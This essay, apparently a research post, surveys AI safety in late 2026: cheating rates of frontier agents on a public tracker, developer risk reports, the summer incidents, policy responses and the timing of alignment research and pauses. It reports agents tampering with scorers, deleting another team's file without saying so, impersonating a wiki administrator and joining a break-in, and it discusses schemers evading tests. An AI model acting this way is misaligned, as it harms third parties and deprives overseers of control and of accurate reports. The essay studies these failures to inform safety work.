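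### How often AI agents cheated in late 2026

If developers fix what they notice, cheating should be one of the first faults to disappear. It is common, it annoys customers, and developers have known about it in their leading models for more than a year. On December 1, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks.

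*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

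| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
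| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Two of the strongest models available, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, are among those that cheat least, so cheating doesn't simply increase with ability. AISI reached a similar conclusion and attributes the differences largely to how developers train their models. The cheating rate fell from 14.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The interval around the newer figure is wide, from 1.2% to 7.8%, but is entirely below the older estimate. This drop is the best evidence here that a developer can reduce a known fault within a few generations.

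The British tests, on earlier models, showed less progress. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The models cheated in about 67, 54 and 60 of their 475 runs each, and differences that small could be chance. Perhaps OpenAI then found a better method for GPT-6.2. But Gray Swan uses different tasks, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable. A lower rate might also mean that newer models cheat in ways the tests miss, although Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them.

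Differences between developers matter as much as the best result. A fix that works at OpenAI doesn't automatically reach a competitor, and the damage might come from the least careful developer's system. How developers rank also depends on which fault is tested. Google's newest models did much better in Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

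Even at the best rate, 0.8%, a company whose agents completed a million such tasks would see about 8,000 cases of cheating. Most would be trivial, but the company would have to find the few that weren't. According to Faisal, Anthropic research published in August found that models that had learned to cheat in training later misbehaved more seriously, so developers have reason to treat even trivial cheating as a warning.

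### Why the risk from Anthropic's models was low

METR's October review is a more direct test of whether developers are learning to keep their systems safe. It attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited abilities. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect higher risk. Examples that Anthropic omitted from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

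As the technology matured, aircraft became safer even while flying faster and carrying more people, because engineers learned what made them crash. When an AI model is harmless because it can't yet do much harm, its developers don't learn anything comparable that would help them make its successor safe.

The same was true of METR's May review of the risk from automated research. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because evidence gathered after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 showed that the model couldn't do the research.

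Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" between its first and second reports, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material. A single change between two broad categories is weak evidence of a trend, but if repairs had kept pace with abilities, the rating should have stayed the same.

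### What companies and governments did after the incidents

The break-ins that became public in the summer of 2026 were close to an ideal warning, because they were real and embarrassing but did limited harm. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems on July 16, and within two weeks Anthropic had searched about 141,000 of its own transcripts for similar cases.

That search missed the January break-in because it overlooked a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them only while assembling material for METR, so outside scrutiny helped before METR had read anything.

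By the end of August, Anthropic had announced changes to its security and alignment work. It also said that its earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, had described both of the alignment problems it blamed for the incidents. Noticing and documenting these problems had not stopped them from later contributing to break-ins at real organisations.

OpenAI may have had a warning too. In May, its agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to coordinate on tasks, at one point impersonating its administrator. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) reports that the company apparently knew about this many months before it became public in September. In July, about 1,200 agents again used an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI knew about the wiki by then, it still didn't prevent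 a very similar incident, and its silence kept other developers from learning about the danger.

OpenAI let Wijk and colleagues work on its premises for two days, then for four more after they raised questions and asked for fuller data. But their investigation did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs, so the public has an independent account of what went wrong but not of whether OpenAI has fixed it.

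Companies also disagreed with their critics about what the incidents meant. Anthropic wrote to Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a faulty setup, not misaligned goals, but later backed away from this claim. Amodei has since said the company could have handled the letter better. The explanation matters because a company that blames the setup will repair that rather than the model's goals.

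In September, Amodei called for developers to slow the pace of progress and promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. In October, Anthropic announced such access for six METR staff. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has close social ties to AI companies and too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it grants. These are serious weaknesses in a regulator, but they matter less if the aim is to find faults the company has overlooked. METR has also already published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic.

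Governments moved more slowly. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action in August, while the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of advanced AI but decided not to publish it. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web reported that the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

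The European Union has stronger powers. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps that month. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But some lawyers argue that the law exempts research, and that exemption could cover the tests that went wrong.

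The warnings led to action, mostly on disclosure, security and outside access. It is less clear whether they led to better-aligned models. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models have low cheating rates, which is encouraging, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the improvement came from the incidents. More than four months after the first disclosure, no government had set a binding limit on the systems involved.

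### When slowness helps

How much a gradual takeoff helps depends on how many times people can find a fault, fix it and check the repair before a similar fault becomes irreversible:

number of attempts ≈ length of the warning period / time for one complete repair

The example of cheating suggests that a repair can take a year or more, even for a known fault. If the warning period lasts three years and a repair takes eighteen months, developers get two attempts. If AI doubles the pace of progress in ability, the warning period shrinks to eighteen months, and developers get only one attempt unless repairs also speed up. AI might speed up repairs, but only if people can trust its work on alignment, which is harder to check than a faster training method.

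More attempts help only with faults that people can detect. To find these faults, developers would have to keep some tests out of training, study real-world use, and let outsiders look for what staff have missed. They would also have to share what they learn, because other companies can't apply a fix they don't know about. These practices cost little compared with training a leading model, and most would be useful whatever the speed of takeoff.

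Stopping is expensive because a developer that finds a fault it can't repair has to hold back its best model, perhaps for a year, while competitors release theirs. If no company is willing to do that and no government can require it, people in a slow takeoff will have time to see a fault becoming more dangerous but won't be able to stop it.

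## When alignment research is worth most if the arrival date is uncertain

A gradual takeoff gives people more chances to learn once powerful systems exist, while a late arrival gives them more years to learn beforehand. A late arrival might therefore mean that most alignment research can wait. Hanson's comparison with the year 1500 suggests that *d*, the difference a piece of work makes, is small when nobody will need it for a long time.

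### The case for waiting

In a 2014 essay, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Toby Ord calls the main problem with early work nearsightedness. Somebody who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer may learn that a different part of AI mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. People who start later can see the danger more clearly and waste less effort. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was less than a tenth as valuable as the same research done later.

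Later researchers will also have better tools. Suppose a safety project needs three years of programming at today's speed, and AI assistants steadily double a programmer's speed every year. A team that starts now and adopts each new tool as it appears finishes in a little under 20 months. A team that waits a year finishes about 24 months from now but works for only about 12 of those months. Waiting therefore delays the result by about five months and saves about seven months of labour. That is worthwhile if nobody needs the result for ten years, but if a developer needs it in 20 months, it will arrive about four months late.

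### Work that gains from an early start

Ord concluded that some work is still best done early. Finding a better direction for the field is worth most early because effort in the wrong direction accumulates until somebody corrects it. Training is also worth most early, because researchers use their skills for the rest of their careers. He suggested that an hour spent on recruiting could yield a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has what he calls serial depth, where each stage must be finished before the next can begin, as with the storeys of a skyscraper. Hiring more people near the deadline doesn't help this kind of research much.

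He was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most. In 2014 he advised concentrating on direction, skills and growth for about a decade, then doing more of the specific research. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040.

That decade is now over. If human-level AI arrives in 2040, nearly half the time Ord was planning for has passed, and if it arrives in 2027, almost none is left. His reasoning therefore supports a much greater emphasis on direct research today than when he wrote.

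### Findings that change which kind of AI to build

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes makes a different case for early work in a reply to Dileep George, who studies AI and neuroscience at Google DeepMind. Both doubt that large language models are the right kind of algorithm for the most powerful AI. They suspect that its core will resemble the learning algorithm of the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which seems to use much the same method for vision, movement and language. George is trying to discover that algorithm and expects people to deal with problems as they arise, but Byrnes wants researchers to work out first how to give such an AI safe motives.

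The order matters because one discovery doesn't automatically lead to the other. Byrnes thinks that human drives, such as hunger and the wish for company, come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, which lie beneath the cortex. People who fully understood the cortical algorithm could build a very capable learner without knowing how to make it care about anyone. He also doesn't expect kindness to appear by itself. If a programmer fixes MuZero's reward at zero, the game-playing system will act at random forever and never start helping the other characters.

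Byrnes expects little warning, even if the technology develops gradually. Hardly anybody pays attention to a new algorithm until it clearly outperforms language models. By then, researchers may have done nearly all the work that a dangerous version requires, and the industry could quickly use its existing chips, software and engineers for the new method. He thinks the time between general attention and serious danger might be a couple of years or zero. Alignment could take much longer, since some approaches might require a map of the connections in a human brain, which seems decades away.

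Language models have done so well in 2026 that Byrnes's starting assumption has become harder to accept. But many people who expect AI to arrive late do so because they think present methods will stall. They already accept his assumption, so they should accept his conclusion too. On their view, studies of the quirks of today's language models may well be obsolete by the time they matter, while work on the motives of a different kind of learner has to be ready before that learner exists. Byrnes is betting on one particular design, though, so the nearsightedness Ord describes is a problem for him too.

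### Two forecasts and two projects

A simple example shows how a change in forecast affects the value of research. Suppose one project, such as better monitoring of today's models, is useful only if an intelligence explosion comes before 2029, and another, such as recruiting students who will need years of training, is useful only if it doesn't. Each is worth 100 units if its condition is met. The example uses three estimates of the chance of an explosion before 2029: Kokotajlo's of roughly 50%, Erdil's of roughly 20%, and 10%, the lower end of the range Erdil gave Patel.

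| Chance of an explosion before 2029 | Expected value of the monitoring project | Expected value of the student project |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 |
| 20% | 20 | 80 |
| 10% | 10 | 90 |

Lowering the probability from 50% to 20% divides the monitoring project's value by 2.5 and multiplies the student project's value by 1.6, while their combined value stays at 100. Expecting slow progress is therefore more a reason to shift effort from the monitoring project to the student project than a reason to do less.

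It isn't a reason for everyone to move. If *q* is the chance of an early explosion, a person should choose the monitoring project when:

(their value on monitoring) / (their value on recruiting) > (1 − *q*) / *q*

The right-hand side is 1 when *q* is 50%, 4 when it is 20%, and 9 when it is 10%. An engineer inside an AI company who would do five times as much good by improving monitoring as by recruiting should stay with monitoring whether *q* is 50% or 20%. Disagreement between those two forecasts changes the best choice only for people whose advantage is between one and four.

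### What the example leaves out

The student project's value counts every future without an early explosion, including those in which alignment makes no difference. If half of the futures without an early explosion are safe whatever anyone does, the student project is worth 25 on the higher forecast and 40 on the lower, and the two projects together are worth 75 and 60. So slowness reduces the need for alignment work, but in this case by only a fifth.

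The example also ignores growth in the number of other people working on the problem. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At that rate, it would be two to six times as large after eight years. If the value of an extra researcher falls in proportion to the size of the field, the student project's 80 units shrink to between 37 and 13. At the low end of that range, the monitoring project is again the better choice, even on Erdil's forecast.

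On the other hand, preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good. Forethought asked what that future would be worth if full automation of AI research came in 2027, 2035 or 2045. One of its two researchers estimated that the 2035 future was 29% more valuable than the 2027 one, and the other estimated 54%, mainly because a very fast transition makes it easier for a handful of people to seize all the power. They rated 2045 well below 2035 because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by then. They admit that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day, so the figures are best taken as a reminder that *L* also depends on the date.

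They conclude that work against AI takeover makes the most difference if full automation of AI research is two to ten years away. Experienced researchers who can start at once should focus on arrival early in that range, and donors on arrival late in it, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year. This advice does not account for how likely each date is.

Most real projects would also be somewhat useful for more than one arrival date. A team that forms to deal with a crisis in 2027 can move on to other problems if the crisis doesn't come. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down the date and that people should plan a portfolio of work together. Individual researchers then don't have to prepare for several dates, but somebody should be preparing for each plausible one.

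### Having AI do the research

The arrival date may matter less if AI itself does most of the alignment research during takeoff. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes the usual plan. Developers first build agents that can run alignment experiments, and confirm that the agents are not scheming (secretly pursuing their own aims). The agents and their human colleagues then study the next generation. If they judge it safe, it joins the work and helps assess its own successor. Developers hope that each generation will be only slightly more capable than the one that checks it.

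The early stages already work to some extent. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports an experiment with agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that each tried to correct one known fault, such as deception or flattery. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each to develop a proposal. Giving the agents the human ideas as a starting point didn't improve their results. The comparison favors the agents a little, because it sets their best methods against proposals that people made only once. Researchers also already knew how to measure these faults.

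Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, worry about tasks that nobody knows how to score, such as deciding what a model's good behaviour in a test implies about its behaviour with real power. People are bad at such judgements, so agents that learn from human approval will learn to make the mistakes that human reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents behave worse on harder work. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

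Combining the evidence is difficult even if each study is sound. Suppose five tests each catch a scheming model four times out of five. If the tests fail independently, such a model passes all five about once in 3,000 attempts. But suppose all five tests depend on the same assumption, and there is a 10% chance that it is wrong and none of them works. The model then has about a 10% chance of passing all five. Thousands of agents with the same training may share many assumptions that no human has noticed.

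Takeoff speed determines how much of this research can happen in time. If half of the 5,200 human-level workers from the earlier hardware example work on alignment, they do 650 years' worth of work in a three-month takeoff and 7,800 in a three-year one. Elapsed time may be a tighter limit than labour. If making the next generation safe takes six experiments in a row, and each needs four weeks of training and two weeks for people to study the results, the series takes 36 weeks. A three-year takeoff leaves time for four such series, but a three-month takeoff is too short for even one, however many agents take part.

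Christiano told Patel that better graders and fixes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, should help for the next few generations of models. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find a way to do this during the intelligence explosion.

Early human research can improve the odds of that plan. An unfinished research agenda is useful if it lets people direct the agents instead of relying on the agents' own sense of what matters. People also need a way to train agents on tasks that people can't judge, for example by breaking a hard question into parts they can check. If they leave the agents to find that method, they will have no good way to tell whether the agents have succeeded.

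### Which problems can wait for later AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) rejects, as a general rule, leaving every problem except alignment to superintelligence. Some people favor this because an aligned superintelligence can solve humanity's other problems, and if alignment fails, those problems no longer matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is right in many cases. For example, there is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI is about to do it far better.

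A problem can't wait if it arrives before the AI that could solve it. For example, a politician or company might use moderately capable AI to take control of a country, and would then also control any superintelligence that came later. Other problems arrive later but still need early work, because treaties take years to negotiate and officials take years to learn a subject. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, machine learning researchers could still refuse together to work for irresponsible companies, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

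Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of getting all of them. Once one country has superintelligence, it has no reason to offer the other a share.

By these tests, alignment is about the worst problem to postpone, because people can't get help from an aligned superintelligence until they have aligned it. They can leave parts of the work to weaker AI, but preparing in advance, for instance by collecting the right data or writing well-defined questions, might let them get that help a few months sooner. A few months could be most of the time available during an intelligence explosion.

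### Whether to bring AI forward

People can try to change the arrival date as well as predict it. OpenAI's 2023 preference for short timelines and a slow takeoff trades a later arrival for a better chance of a slow takeoff. Sympathetic writers who filled in the reasoning that year agreed that a late, slow takeoff would be better still, but they thought an early start made a slow takeoff more likely. One reason was the smaller hardware overhang. Another was that only a handful of companies, all Western and mostly worried about safety, were then at the frontier, so they might manage to slow down together.

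The trade makes sense only if a month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it. It may be, because researchers can then study the systems that worry them, and governments tend to regulate what they can see.

A pause makes the same trade in reverse. Suppose computing power and algorithms each account for half of AI progress, and governments ban all work on new models and algorithms for six months while chip factories keep running. When the ban ends, developers quickly catch up on the hardware half, which is worth three months of progress. People have gained six months with today's AI and lost three with the more powerful AI that comes later. The pause is a good idea unless a month with the later AI is more than twice as valuable as a month with today's.

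One objection to OpenAI's view is that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology rather than on any company's choice. OpenAI has much more influence over how soon AI arrives, so it could end up with an early arrival and a fast takeoff, the combination that leaves people the least time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies a version of the trade to algorithms. If researchers find the easy improvements now, fewer will be left for AI to find later, so the software explosion will be shorter and its peak less extreme. This might have been good advice when people did nearly all the research. It looks much riskier if AI already causes most of the acceleration at a leading company, as METR believes, because faster algorithmic progress may then start the explosion.

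### What a pause would have to stop

In *We’re Not Ready* (2023), Karnofsky worried that a campaign for a pause might produce only a partial one. Governments might ban large training runs for a while but allow work on algorithms, on improving finished models and on expanding the supply of chips. Progress would then jump when the ban ended.

Recent modelling supports this worry. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. He thinks the true delay would be slightly longer.

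In November, Christiano called for a pause that would last until developers fix their security. It would cover algorithmic progress, which Karnofsky feared a ban would miss. If a developer reaches the middle of an intelligence explosion with poor security, China could steal the system, so the developer would feel unable to slow down even if it saw its own models going wrong. Mowshowitz quotes Christiano as saying that slowing down at that point would be "very costly and painful". A pause now would let developers slow down later, when it might matter most.

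The overhang objection still has some force against this proposal. If the stock of chips doubles every nine months, a nine-month pause on algorithms would double the number of automated researchers that could start work when it ended. Whether the pause is still worthwhile depends on how developers use it. Fixing their security would give them a benefit that the extra chips don't cancel, but they may end up worse off if they only wait.

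Anthropic's chief executive wants to slow down without stopping. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states must not build it first. He proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, in which a developer could not use a significantly better model to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days. Lifland estimates the median delays as follows, if the rule applied throughout takeoff:

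| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost too short to merit comment. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He now thinks slowing to 85 would be a more accurate comparison, and wants the driver to stop. If six more generations of models come between the start of self-improvement and the most dangerous systems, waiting 14 days for each adds at most 84 days.

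Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. One reason, given in the subtitle of his debate with Kokotajlo, is that people "still won't understand what's at stake". If voters and officials see no need for a pause, it might not last and might be harder to repeat.

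Much of the disagreement between Amodei and Lifland is about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rarely mentions international agreements. Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from being able to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with AI's help. Waiting periods might be enough if researchers need a few more months, but if they need ten years, no company or country acting alone can provide them, because a rival would catch up long before they finished.
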